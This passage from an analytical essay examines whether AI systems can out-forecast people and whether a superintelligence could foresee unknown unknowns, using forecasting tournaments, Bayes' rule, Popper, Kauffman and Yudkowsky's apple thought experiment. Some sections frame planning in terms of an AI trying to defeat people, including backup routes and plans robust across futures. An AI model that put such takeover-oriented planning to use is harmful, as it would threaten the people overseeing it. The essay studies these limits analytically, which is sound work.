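Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, was also skeptical, writing in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. One reason for the earlier doubt was that models lack the judgment people gain from living in the world. He now suspects that people often use judgment only because a full analysis would take too long. He estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take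 a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

### Ceiling or passing point

Arithmetic shows that neither side can have reached the limit exactly. If two people give probabilities a and b, the midpoint has a Brier score equal to the average of their two scores minus (a − b)²/4. So when two forecasters are equally accurate overall but sometimes disagree, averaging their forecasts gives a better score than either gets alone.

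Bots and professionals clearly disagree, or neither team would have won any questions by much. Averaging their forecasts would improve the Brier score by 0.0025 if they typically differ by 10 percentage points, and by 0.01 if they differ by 20. The larger gain is about a tenth of the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. These gains are a minimum for the possible improvement, because a better forecaster might also use facts that both sides missed.

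AI forecasters also have faults that look fixable. De Neufville reports that they can't read some web pages that people can, and are sometimes overconfident or misapply the rules of probability. Fixing these faults should improve their scores unless something else limits them.

Recent scores are consistent with bots either improving steadily or having stopped improving. Alexander estimates that bots improve by about 0.9 Metaculus points a month, which would add 3.6 points between the spring and summer seasons. The bot team gained only one point, but the spring score alone has a margin of error of 3.6 points.

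In July, Alexander expected the answer to become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. If AI forecasters level off at the human level, that wouldn't quite prove Narayanan and Kapoor right, because a system that relies on market prices will tend to stay near the market's accuracy even if a more independent forecaster could be much more accurate.

Stories of trading profits are weak evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts, though some people think such profits have already settled the question. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent.

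Founders with large profits are more likely to talk about them. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about sixteen doublings, and if 65,536 people each bet everything on sixteen coin tosses in a row, on average one would win them all. A bot that bets on hundreds of markets a week probably isn't just lucky, but its profits may come from speed. It can find and bet on small pricing mistakes before people do, even if any good forecaster would recognize them. The Kalshi founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy money.

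AI forecasters are faster and cheaper than human ones, which is an advantage even if they are no more accurate. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7 percent and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system said 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An organization with AI forecasters could check thousands of decisions that rivals without them have to make on instinct.

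### How far ahead

Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament opened and closed between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions about events from a week to ten years away, but most of those with known answers are short-range. Both report scores that combine questions over different time ranges, which can hide a lead at a particular range.

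An AI could be much better than people at forecasting events a year away but only match them on events next week, which are easy for both, and on events in 20 years, where neither can do better than long-run averages. A test with many questions at those two extremes would show little difference between the AI and people.

To find out whether parity is a ceiling, researchers would need to give people and successive AI models the same questions at several distances. The possible results would mean different things:

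| Result as AI models improve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AI stays level with professionals at every distance | Both are near the limit, or AI depends on the same crowd forecasts |
| AI pulls ahead at some months' distance, but nobody beats long-run averages at five years | People had headroom, but the prediction horizon stays where it was |
| AI beats long-run averages at distances where professionals can't | Better forecasters can move the prediction horizon itself |

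The first pattern would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, especially if it held for AI systems without access to market prices. Barak and Edelman would presumably expect AI's lead to shrink as the distance grows.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives a reason to expect a fairly short forecasting horizon. Unlike the weather, governments and companies react to one another's moves, so a forecast made far ahead has to anticipate many rounds of reactions. The article argues this without measuring how quickly accuracy falls over longer horizons.

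We can't score a five-year forecast made in 2026 until 2031. Testing models on past events is quicker, but a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it on the web. The most useful evidence in the next year or two will probably come from questions that resolve in six to eighteen months, a range in which Tetlock's superforecasters clearly outperformed other people.

### Forecasts for choosing what to do

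Forecasting tournaments mostly test the ability to predict what will happen. Being good at that doesn't automatically make someone good at predicting how their own choices would change the outcome, which they need to do when planning to defeat an opponent.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers told Alexander that models had probably improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

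Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If the Democrats win because the economy is already failing, their victory will tend to come before a crash that they did nothing to cause. A forecaster who wants to estimate the effect of the victory has to compare cases in which the economy and other conditions were the same. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through one at a time, but an AI could do so with little compute. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has measured how well it works.

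The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see how often the change makes a difference. Like chess, Freeciv has fixed rules and can be replayed at will, so good results would show that a model can separate cause from coincidence in the game, but wouldn't show that it can do so for a real government.

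Forecasters have also done badly on the progress of AI itself, where past rates of change are a poor guide. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September. Tournaments can score forecasters only on events that someone thought to ask about, as happened here.

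## Unknown unknowns and knowledge that does not exist yet

An unknown unknown is a possibility that a forecaster has not thought of and so has given no probability. The forecasters who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 had at least considered that it might, but plans often fail because of something nobody considered. If the world is full of unknown unknowns, a superintelligence could correctly calculate the probability of every possibility it had thought of and still be surprised.

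### Known odds, unknown odds and a wasp

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now also study unawareness, where people haven't thought of the possibility at all. Suppose someone is about to reach into a bag of marbles:

| State | What is in the bag | What the person believes |
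|---|---|---|
| Risk | 30 red marbles and 70 blue | Exactly that |
| Uncertainty | Red and blue marbles | Red and blue, in some unknown mix |
| Unawareness | Red and blue marbles and a wasp | Only marbles |

A person who doesn't know the mix of marbles can start with a guess and improve it with every draw. After fifty draws, the guess will be fairly good, but the person will have learned nothing about the wasp.

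An unknown unknown is always unknown to someone in particular. Whoever puts a wasp in a bag knows it is there, even if the possibility never occurs to the person who opens the bag. A better-informed mind can list more possibilities, but there is dispute over how many more it can list before events reveal them.

### Why evidence can't lengthen the list

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

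Imagine a physician in Naples in 1495 who examines one of Europe's first syphilis patients. The physician has never heard of syphilis and considers three diagnoses. The numbers are invented:

| Diagnosis | Probability before the examination | Chance of these symptoms | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leprosy | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| Smallpox | 30% | 1 in 2,000 | 20% |
| Scabies | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

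The physician has followed Bayes' rule correctly and is now more confident of a wrong diagnosis, because the rule moves probability among the listed hypotheses but can't add a new one.

Under the three diagnoses taken together, these symptoms had a chance of only about 1 in 1,300, so a careful physician would suspect that the list is incomplete. Adding "some other disease" at 5 percent doesn't solve the problem, because the physician would then need to know how likely that disease is to produce these symptoms, and that depends on which disease it is.

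Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, restricted the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges they can't cross until they come to them.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) points out that Savage said it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though some economists now apply it everywhere. The axioms only require a person's bets to be consistent with one another, so a gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy all of them and still lose steadily. Savage expected people to work out in advance what they would believe after every possible piece of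 evidence, and to adjust their gut feelings until these beliefs were consistent, which they can't do if they can't list the possible evidence.

Binmore thinks more computing power would not remove the problem, because a large world always exceeds the capacity to explore it. That seems right, but whether a world counts as small depends on the mind exploring it. Tic-tac-toe is small for an adult but large for a four-year-old. Checkers became small in 2007, when researchers at the University of Alberta finished a computer proof that perfect play leads to a draw. Many worlds that are large for people would presumably be small for a superintelligence. It would still face large ones, and other powerful AIs would make the world larger for every planner in it.

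### Making room for a discovery

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how a rational person might revise probabilities when the list of possibilities grows. It starts with acts and consequences, and defines a state of the world as a full account of which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence raises this to 3² = 9. Adding a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

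In one of their examples, Columbus presumably considered that he might sink, turn back or reach India, but he could not have listed finding a new continent as a possible consequence. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was instead a new act, because people already knew about electricity and explosions but not this way of producing them.

Sometimes people know both the act and the consequence but miss the link between them. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the doctors gave the link a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

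Their own rule is that new possibilities reduce the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. If the physician in Naples hears about syphilis and gives it a 40 percent chance for the next patient, leprosy falls from 60 to 36 percent, smallpox from 30 to 18 and scabies from 10 to 6, so the old diagnoses keep their ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. If the physician then rules out syphilis for that patient, Bayes' rule restores the original figures. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it is the reverse of this update.

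The rule doesn't determine the 40 percent, and keeping the ratio fixed isn't always sensible. If many earlier "lepers" really had syphilis, leprosy was never as common as the physician thought, and its probability should fall proportionally more than the others. The rule also applies only after somebody has made the discovery, so it can help a planner recover from a surprise in an orderly way but not foresee one.

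### Counting what is missing

A planner can sometimes estimate how often surprises will come without knowing what they will be. Suppose a railway company has sorted its last 100 breakdowns by cause. Most had familiar causes, such as a stuck door, but 12 had causes that appear in the log only once. A method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking puts the chance that the next breakdown will have a cause not yet in the log at about 12 in 100.

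The reason is that 12 of the 100 breakdowns have a cause that appears nowhere among the other 99. If we picked one of the 100 at random and treated it as if it hadn't happened yet, there would be a 12% chance that its cause was new. If breakdowns keep arising in the same way, the next one is much like the one picked at random. In general, the estimate is n₁/n, where n is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

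If the company expects 50 breakdowns next year, about six should have causes missing from today's log, and it can budget staff time for those six without knowing what the causes will be.

The estimate covers how often surprises happen but not how serious they are. Five of the six might be trivial and the other might close the line for a month. The estimate also becomes less accurate further into the future. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved in *Optimal prediction of the number of unseen species* (2016) that, given a sample of n observations, no method can reliably predict the number of new kinds in a future sample more than roughly log n times as large.

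A more serious limitation is that the source of the data has to stay the same. If the company buys new trains, the old log is a poor guide to how they will fail. And a saboteur who has read the log can pick a cause that isn't in it.

A well-informed AI could probably reduce the 12 percent by reading other railways' logs, because a cause that is new to one company may be routine at another, but causes that are new to everyone would remain.

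### Popper's argument

New scientific knowledge is by definition new to everyone. The philosopher Karl Popper used this to argue that nobody can predict history. His target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people foretell its next stages, as Marx thought he could foretell the end of capitalism. The argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) runs roughly as follows:

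1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. To predict a future discovery in full is already to have made it. In Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".
3. So nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods.

**Conclusion:** Nobody can predict the future course of history.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to bring mass starvation. Malthus couldn't take account of what people later learned about growing food and limiting births.

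Popper didn't think this ruled out every social forecast. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, including economic ones, and rejected only those that depend on the growth of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers could predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while society is neither. Most tournament questions are about events only months away, so new knowledge has little time to change the answers.

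The second step is weaker than it looks because, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues, Popper makes it true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows any of it, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge exists. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows the answers they don't know, but gives no reason to think there are any questions the class can't answer. The article still predicts many unforeseen discoveries, but it bases this on the historical record rather than on Popper's logic.

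People can also foresee part of a discovery. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms can split. He did not yet know what would make one work, and the first elements he tried, beryllium and indium, were the wrong ones.

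The skeptical argument's third premise is that thought alone can't supply missing possibilities or missing facts. Szilard found the possibility by thinking, but it took experiments to establish the fact. A superintelligence might do what Szilard did far more often than people do and have a long list of ideas worth testing, but it couldn't tell from the list alone which ones work.

Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against several critics but finds that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of historicism. Its first step makes a general claim about what drives history, the kind of claim Popper distrusted.

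### Can one mind foresee another's discoveries?

Popper thought he could prove that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. His claim doesn't cover predicting other people's results, which would matter more to a superintelligence competing with them.

No machine can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it says yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it says no, it is wrong because its answer was no. *Physical limits of inference*, a 2007 paper by David Wolpert, a mathematician at the Santa Fe Institute, develops this contradiction into a theorem that holds in any universe, even one without chaos or quantum effects. Laplace's intellect therefore couldn't exist inside the world it predicts, however much it knew and however fast it calculated.

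The theorem guarantees only that every predictor fails on at least one question, and that question may be as contrived as this one. A machine could fail on it and still predict nearly everything that matters.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, also considers two minds that predict each other. Ask Bob whether Alice is thinking yes, and ask Alice whether Bob is not thinking yes. If Alice thinks yes, Bob must think yes to be right, and then Alice is wrong. If Alice thinks no, Bob must think no, and Alice is wrong again. So two independent minds can't both be guaranteed to predict each other. ("Independent" here means that the question put to one doesn't restrict the questions someone can put to the other.)

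Wolpert showed mathematically that in any group of independent minds, at most one can predict all the others. He didn't show that such a mind could exist in practice, but it is logically possible for a superintelligence to foresee human discoveries.

People can often predict what someone else will discover if they already know it themselves. A chemistry teacher, for example, knows what the class will discover on Friday. An AI that had already worked out how to make a better battery could likewise predict that human laboratories would eventually work it out too. But it couldn't predict the result of an experiment that nobody, including the AI, could yet work out or run.

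The date of a discovery is harder to predict than the discovery itself. A commenter on Samizdata's *Historicism and science* (2009) points out that Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy about 2,000 years ago, and the railway followed some eighteen centuries later. Someone who understood steam perfectly might have expected the railway much sooner.

The Samizdata essay imagines scientists in the far future who have studied hundreds of alien civilizations. These scientists might be able to predict the course of a less advanced civilization, but not of their own. Similarly, an AI that took part in human affairs couldn't predict history as a whole, because its own discoveries would change history.

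Being unable to predict future knowledge may not be much of a handicap in a conflict. Stockfish wins chess games without working out its later moves in advance.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that the problem is more fundamental than missing knowledge. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he asks for a list of all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and the list never ends. Unlike the whole numbers, which are also endless, the uses have no natural order. Kauffman concludes that no procedure could list them all or search for new ones.

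Evolution keeps finding new uses for old parts. For example, Kauffman holds that the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that keeps a fish at its depth, came from the lungs of early fish. He uses the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things one step away from what already exists. Swim bladders entered it only once fish had lungs, so each new organism changes what can come next. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) concludes that no law determines how life will evolve. Kauffman extends the argument to the economy.

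*Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) compares evolution with tossing a coin 10,000 times. The tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible results, too many to write down, but we know in advance what they all are, so we can calculate the odds. With evolution, nobody knows the full set of possible results, and Kauffman says that nobody can assign probabilities without knowing that set.

Strictly speaking, the screwdriver argument doesn't prove its conclusion. A program could print every English sentence in order of length, and the output would eventually include a description of every use that English can describe. Most of the output would be nonsense, and the hard part would be picking out the sentences that describe something useful. Kauffman could answer that some uses will need concepts that don't exist yet, though people usually explain new concepts in terms of old ones.

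*Biocosmology* (2022) makes a more cautious claim, that predictive laws for biology are "at the very least" a practical impossibility, and notes that others think they are impossible in principle. Practical impossibility is enough to rule out a plan that depends on foreseeing everything, but one planner can still do better than another. If one person can think of 40 uses for a screwdriver and another can think of 400, neither has a complete list, but the second is more likely to think of one that gets them out of a locked room.

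Evolution is the best evidence that new uses can be found without a full list of possible uses. Natural selection produces them by trial and error, without foresight.

### Can machines master complex systems?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith take a similar idea further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that minds and societies are complex systems that keep changing, depend heavily on context and don't settle into stable patterns, so no mathematical model can describe them well enough to predict their behavior. They conclude that because computers can run only mathematical models, no computer could equal human intelligence or master the world humans live in.

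People also lack an adequate model of society, yet they manage in it. A shopkeeper can bargain with a difficult customer without a theory of minds. If mastering complex systems requires an accurate model, then nobody has mastered them, and an AI needs only to do better than people. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people have some other ability, shaped by evolution, that no computer can copy. But their argument would then depend on that claim, which the limits of mathematical modeling don't establish.

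Results since 2022 also count against them. They had argued that machines couldn't hold a real conversation and so couldn't pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time. Such a short test doesn't show that a program could master society, but GPT-4.5 passed it without equations for conversation, just as GraphCast forecasts the weather without equations for the weather. A program can learn useful regularities from examples of a system that nobody can fully model.

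*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, argues more moderately that a superintelligence would be very good at solving problems that need a better idea. Other problems require missing data or a process that has to run its course. Often nobody can tell which kind a problem is without trying to solve it. For example, by the essay's figures, only about 600 of some 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment, and nobody can say which of the others have an easy cure.

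Some mathematics supports this. No general procedure can find the shortest description of any given data, so none can always tell whether a simpler pattern remains. The essay notes that such theorems cover all possible cases together and don't show that any particular problem is hard. But an AI could face this kind of uncertainty about its own plans and be unable to tell whether a research project will take a week or ten years.

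### Who writes the questions?

Forecasting tournaments can't show how well AI copes with unknown unknowns, because the organizers choose the questions. A survey about AI progress in 2025 shows what such questions can miss. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the results, the 421 participants' median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That error was large but measurable. Another question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models pose through persuasion from medium to high, and the median answer was a 40 percent chance. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, an outcome that the survey's two options, yes and no, didn't cover.

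To test the missing skill, researchers could ask people and AI systems to write separate lists of what might go wrong with a project, then check later which lists included the events that mattered. They could make a first estimate of how many problems both lists missed without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an AI lists 40 possible problems, a group of people lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The AI has found 12 of the people's 30, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all possible problems, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. Together the lists contain 58, so 42 are still missing.

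This assumes that the two lists are independent. If people and AI overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total will be higher than 100. This is a serious concern when the lists come from several AI models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave many language models the same open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most described it as a river or a weaver. A list from ten such models may therefore add little to a list from one.

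AI systems can quickly produce long lists of scenarios, so an AI no more imaginative than a person could still cover more possibilities. Someone then has to decide which of 10,000 scenarios deserve attention, which again requires judging their probabilities.

### Planning for what nobody listed

Planners can prepare for some surprises without identifying them. The railway company can keep a spare train, which is useful whether the regular one is out of service because of a broken door or a fault no one has ever seen. It can avoid long commitments, for example by leasing carriages for a year instead of buying them. It can also monitor delays across the network, which would show that something is wrong before anyone knows the cause.

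Popper recommended something similar for governments under the name "piecemeal social engineering". A government should pursue one specific goal at a time so that it can see unintended harm and correct it. This is closed-loop control applied to politics, and Popper proposed it because he thought nobody could know the future.

Any planner can use these methods, including an AI that wants to defeat people. *The Structure of Opacity* predicts that a superintelligence would be good at finding actions that work across many possible futures. A superintelligence with other ways to reach its goal would not have to foresee which part of a plan will fail.

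Backup plans can raise the chance of success only so far. Suppose a planner has three independent routes to a goal, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that some unlisted event blocks every route, the chance of success falls to 0.8 × 87.5, or 70 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 80 percent.

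Backups also cost money that a planner with few resources may not have. And a precaution can create a new danger, as the bowls of water under the hospital beds in Panama did.

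## How much can be worked out from data already in hand

The French doctors in Panama could have read about the danger of mosquitoes. In 1881, the year the French began work on the canal, the Cuban physician Carlos Finlay proposed that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. Few doctors believed him until experiments near Havana confirmed his theory in 1900.

A much better reasoner might have seen in 1881, from facts doctors already had, that Finlay was probably right. If so, the long delay came from poor reasoning rather than missing evidence. The skeptical argument's third premise, that thought alone can't supply missing facts, is less of an obstacle if existing records contain many answers that nobody has worked out.

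### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the extreme claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. It might not be the AI's leading theory by then, but the AI would be seriously considering it.

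In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice that stars are flickering in a code, at one bit per second. After a month and a half they have received one image of about 4.2 million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. By the third image, they have a good theory of how objects move in the senders' five-dimensional world. The people represent a fast-thinking AI, and the slow, rather dim senders represent us.

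The story is fiction, but the reasoning behind it comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no real computer could carry out in full:

1. List every computer program that could have produced the data.
2. Give a program that is n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simple programs count for more.
3. Discard every program whose output doesn't match the data.
4. Predict what comes next from the remaining programs, according to their weights.

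A theory that takes n bits to write down starts out improbable, but about n bits of evidence can make up for that. The basic laws of physics seem to be short. One participant in a later debate about the story guessed they would fit in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits.

Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But twenty halvings are enough to reduce a million equally likely theories to one, so three frames appear to contain far more information than an AI would need.

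### What the frames leave out

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, agrees that an AI would learn a great deal from the first frames. Two frames of a slowly turning apple could reveal that the world has solid objects and three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. The returns then diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Even millions of bits are no use if they are unrelated to the question, which is why a better camera adds almost nothing if the lens cap is on.

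Very few of the bits in a video of falling apples have to do with gravity. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. Two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. That force alone would move each apple about 1.3 nanometers in ten seconds, or about a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers one millimeter. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.)

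To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, with its center thousands of kilometers away. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Even an AI that guessed correctly couldn't tell how the force weakens with distance. During a one-meter drop, the apple's position under an inverse-square law would differ from its position under an inverse-cube law by no more than a thousandth of a millimeter.

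titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The essay shows a picture of an apple and another of grass, and invites readers to work out how an AI could get from these to general relativity. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made without either Newton's theory or Einstein's. One reader objected that even a fake apple must come from a universe that produced programmers, which is some evidence about its physics.

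titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would find general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's words also allow a weaker reading, on which the theory is merely one of the AI's live ideas. That is more plausible, because an AI that had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces might well have thought of it. But then it did most of the work before it saw the apple, and the three frames contributed very little.

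### The cost of getting from laws to pixels

The debate that followed was mostly about how to count the bits. One reader defended Yudkowsky by comparing the short laws of physics with the megabytes in a picture. Another replied that to predict pixels, a theory must also specify that a camera is taking a picture on a planet of a certain size where apples grow. The second reader argued that these "bridge rules" take many more bits to write down than the laws do.

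If the laws take 8,000 bits and the bridge rules take 8 million, the laws are only 0.1 percent of the whole description. A program that draws an apple and lowers it by a larger step each frame doesn't have to describe a planet or a camera, yet it predicts the next frame about as well as the true theory. Each bit it saves doubles its weight, so it far outweighs the true theory. The first reader answered that the bridge rules might fit into a few megabytes and that a gigabyte of video could be enough, but neither side calculated the actual number.

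More variety in the data would probably help more than a longer video. The apple program would need extra code for a thrown stone, a swinging lamp and the moon, whereas Newton's law covers all four, so with enough variety the program with the general law becomes the shorter one. Three frames of one apple are close to the worst case for discovering general laws. An AI trained on much of what people have written is in a far better position, and titotal accepts that no real AI would be as restricted as the one in the thought experiment.

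Another reader suggested that general relativity could be simpler than it looks, because its main equation is short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal replied that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use only a constant downward acceleration. The reader objected that this confuses a law that is quick to compute with one that is short to state. The objection is fair for the laws of a whole universe, but for three frames of a falling apple, constant acceleration is both quicker to compute and shorter to state.

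The European Space Agency has tried something like Yudkowsky's story on real people. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) describes how one of the agency's Mars orbiters transmitted a simulated alien message in May 2023 as part of an art project. About 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio signal in ten days. Decoding it took until June 2024, when a father and daughter worked out that its five clusters of dots were amino acids. The volunteers had all the data for a year, so a better thinker could have finished much sooner. But recognizing amino acids required chemistry that people had learned in laboratories.

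### What no reasoner can get from the data

Bayes' rule gives an exact limit on what data can do. For two theories A and B:

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same data to within measurement noise, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. No intelligence can use that data to tell the two theories apart. It can prefer the simpler one, but it had the same reason to do so before seeing the data.

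Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem with Mercury, whose orbit rotates 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's law predicts from the pull of the known planets. Many suspected an undiscovered planet near the sun, which they called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's extra rotation alone couldn't show whether the cause was a hidden planet or a mistake in the law. Astronomers had to look for Vulcan to find out, and they never found it.

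Even when theories predict different results, a test with k possible outcomes yields at most log₂(k) bits of information on average. A balance scale has three possible outcomes (left side heavier, right side heavier, level), so one weighing yields at most log₂(3), or about 1.58, bits on average.

Suppose one of 27 coins is slightly heavier than the rest. Someone who compares the coins in pairs may need 13 weighings. A cleverer person weighs nine coins against another nine to find which group of nine contains the heavy coin, then does the same with groups of three and finally with single coins. That takes three weighings. No one can guarantee success with two, because two weighings have only nine possible results and there are 27 coins to tell apart. So greater intelligence can reduce the number of weighings needed from 13 to three, but no further.

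### What Einstein started with

Both sides cite Einstein, who seems to have learned a great deal about gravity from very little evidence. He started in 1907 and published the final equations in November 1915. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, and Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describe much of what physicists knew by then:

| Available to Einstein | Where it came from |
|---|---|
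| Objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass | Tests that began with Galileo and Newton and had reached a precision of about one part in a billion |
| Light's measured speed doesn't depend on the Earth's motion | An 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley, with mirrors on a stone slab floating in mercury |
| The equations of electricity and magnetism | Work by Faraday, Maxwell and Hertz |
| Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century | Long series of telescope observations |
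| The geometry of curved spaces | Mathematics that Riemann had worked out without any physical data |

Very little of this is visible in a video of an apple, though it takes few bits to record. A two-digit number such as 43 carries at most log₂(100), or about seven bits, compared with 7.4 million in a webcam frame. Astronomers needed generations of observation to obtain those seven bits, which were more useful to Einstein than any number of pictures of an apple.

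Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before anyone tested it on new data. The test came in May 1919, when Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson used photographs of a solar eclipse to measure how much the sun's gravity bends starlight. The result agreed with Einstein's prediction of 1.75 arcseconds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that waiting for this test held up no real progress, since the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against hindsight bias and cheating, and that a better reasoner wouldn't need this safeguard.

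Yudkowsky and Soares are largely right about 1915. General relativity gave the correct figure for the anomalous shift in Mercury's orbit without any adjustable number, which is strong evidence for the theory whether or not Einstein knew the figure beforehand. But the eclipse test came three and a half years after the final equations, not eight years as they say. Eight years is correct only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight. That figure was about half the right size, and he corrected it by further thought before anyone had measured the bending. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, although even the best thinker on the subject had the wrong answer for four years.

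Observation also helped to correct Einstein. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, then rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity. Einstein defended a faulty alternative for two years. He gave it up partly because it didn't fit Mercury's orbit. On November 18, 1915, he showed that his new equations did fit the orbit, and he reached the final version a week later.

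titotal draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that physicists discovered their laws by building special equipment to isolate one variable at a time. The two lessons are compatible. A superintelligence in 1907 could probably have reached general relativity much faster than Einstein did, because the facts were there and most of the delay came from errors in reasoning. A superintelligence in 1600 would have lacked nearly everything in the table except whatever mathematics it could work out for itself.

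### Can language models make the jump?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks today's language models couldn't have done what Einstein did even in 1907. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction finds patterns in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, and he finds it plausible that one could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

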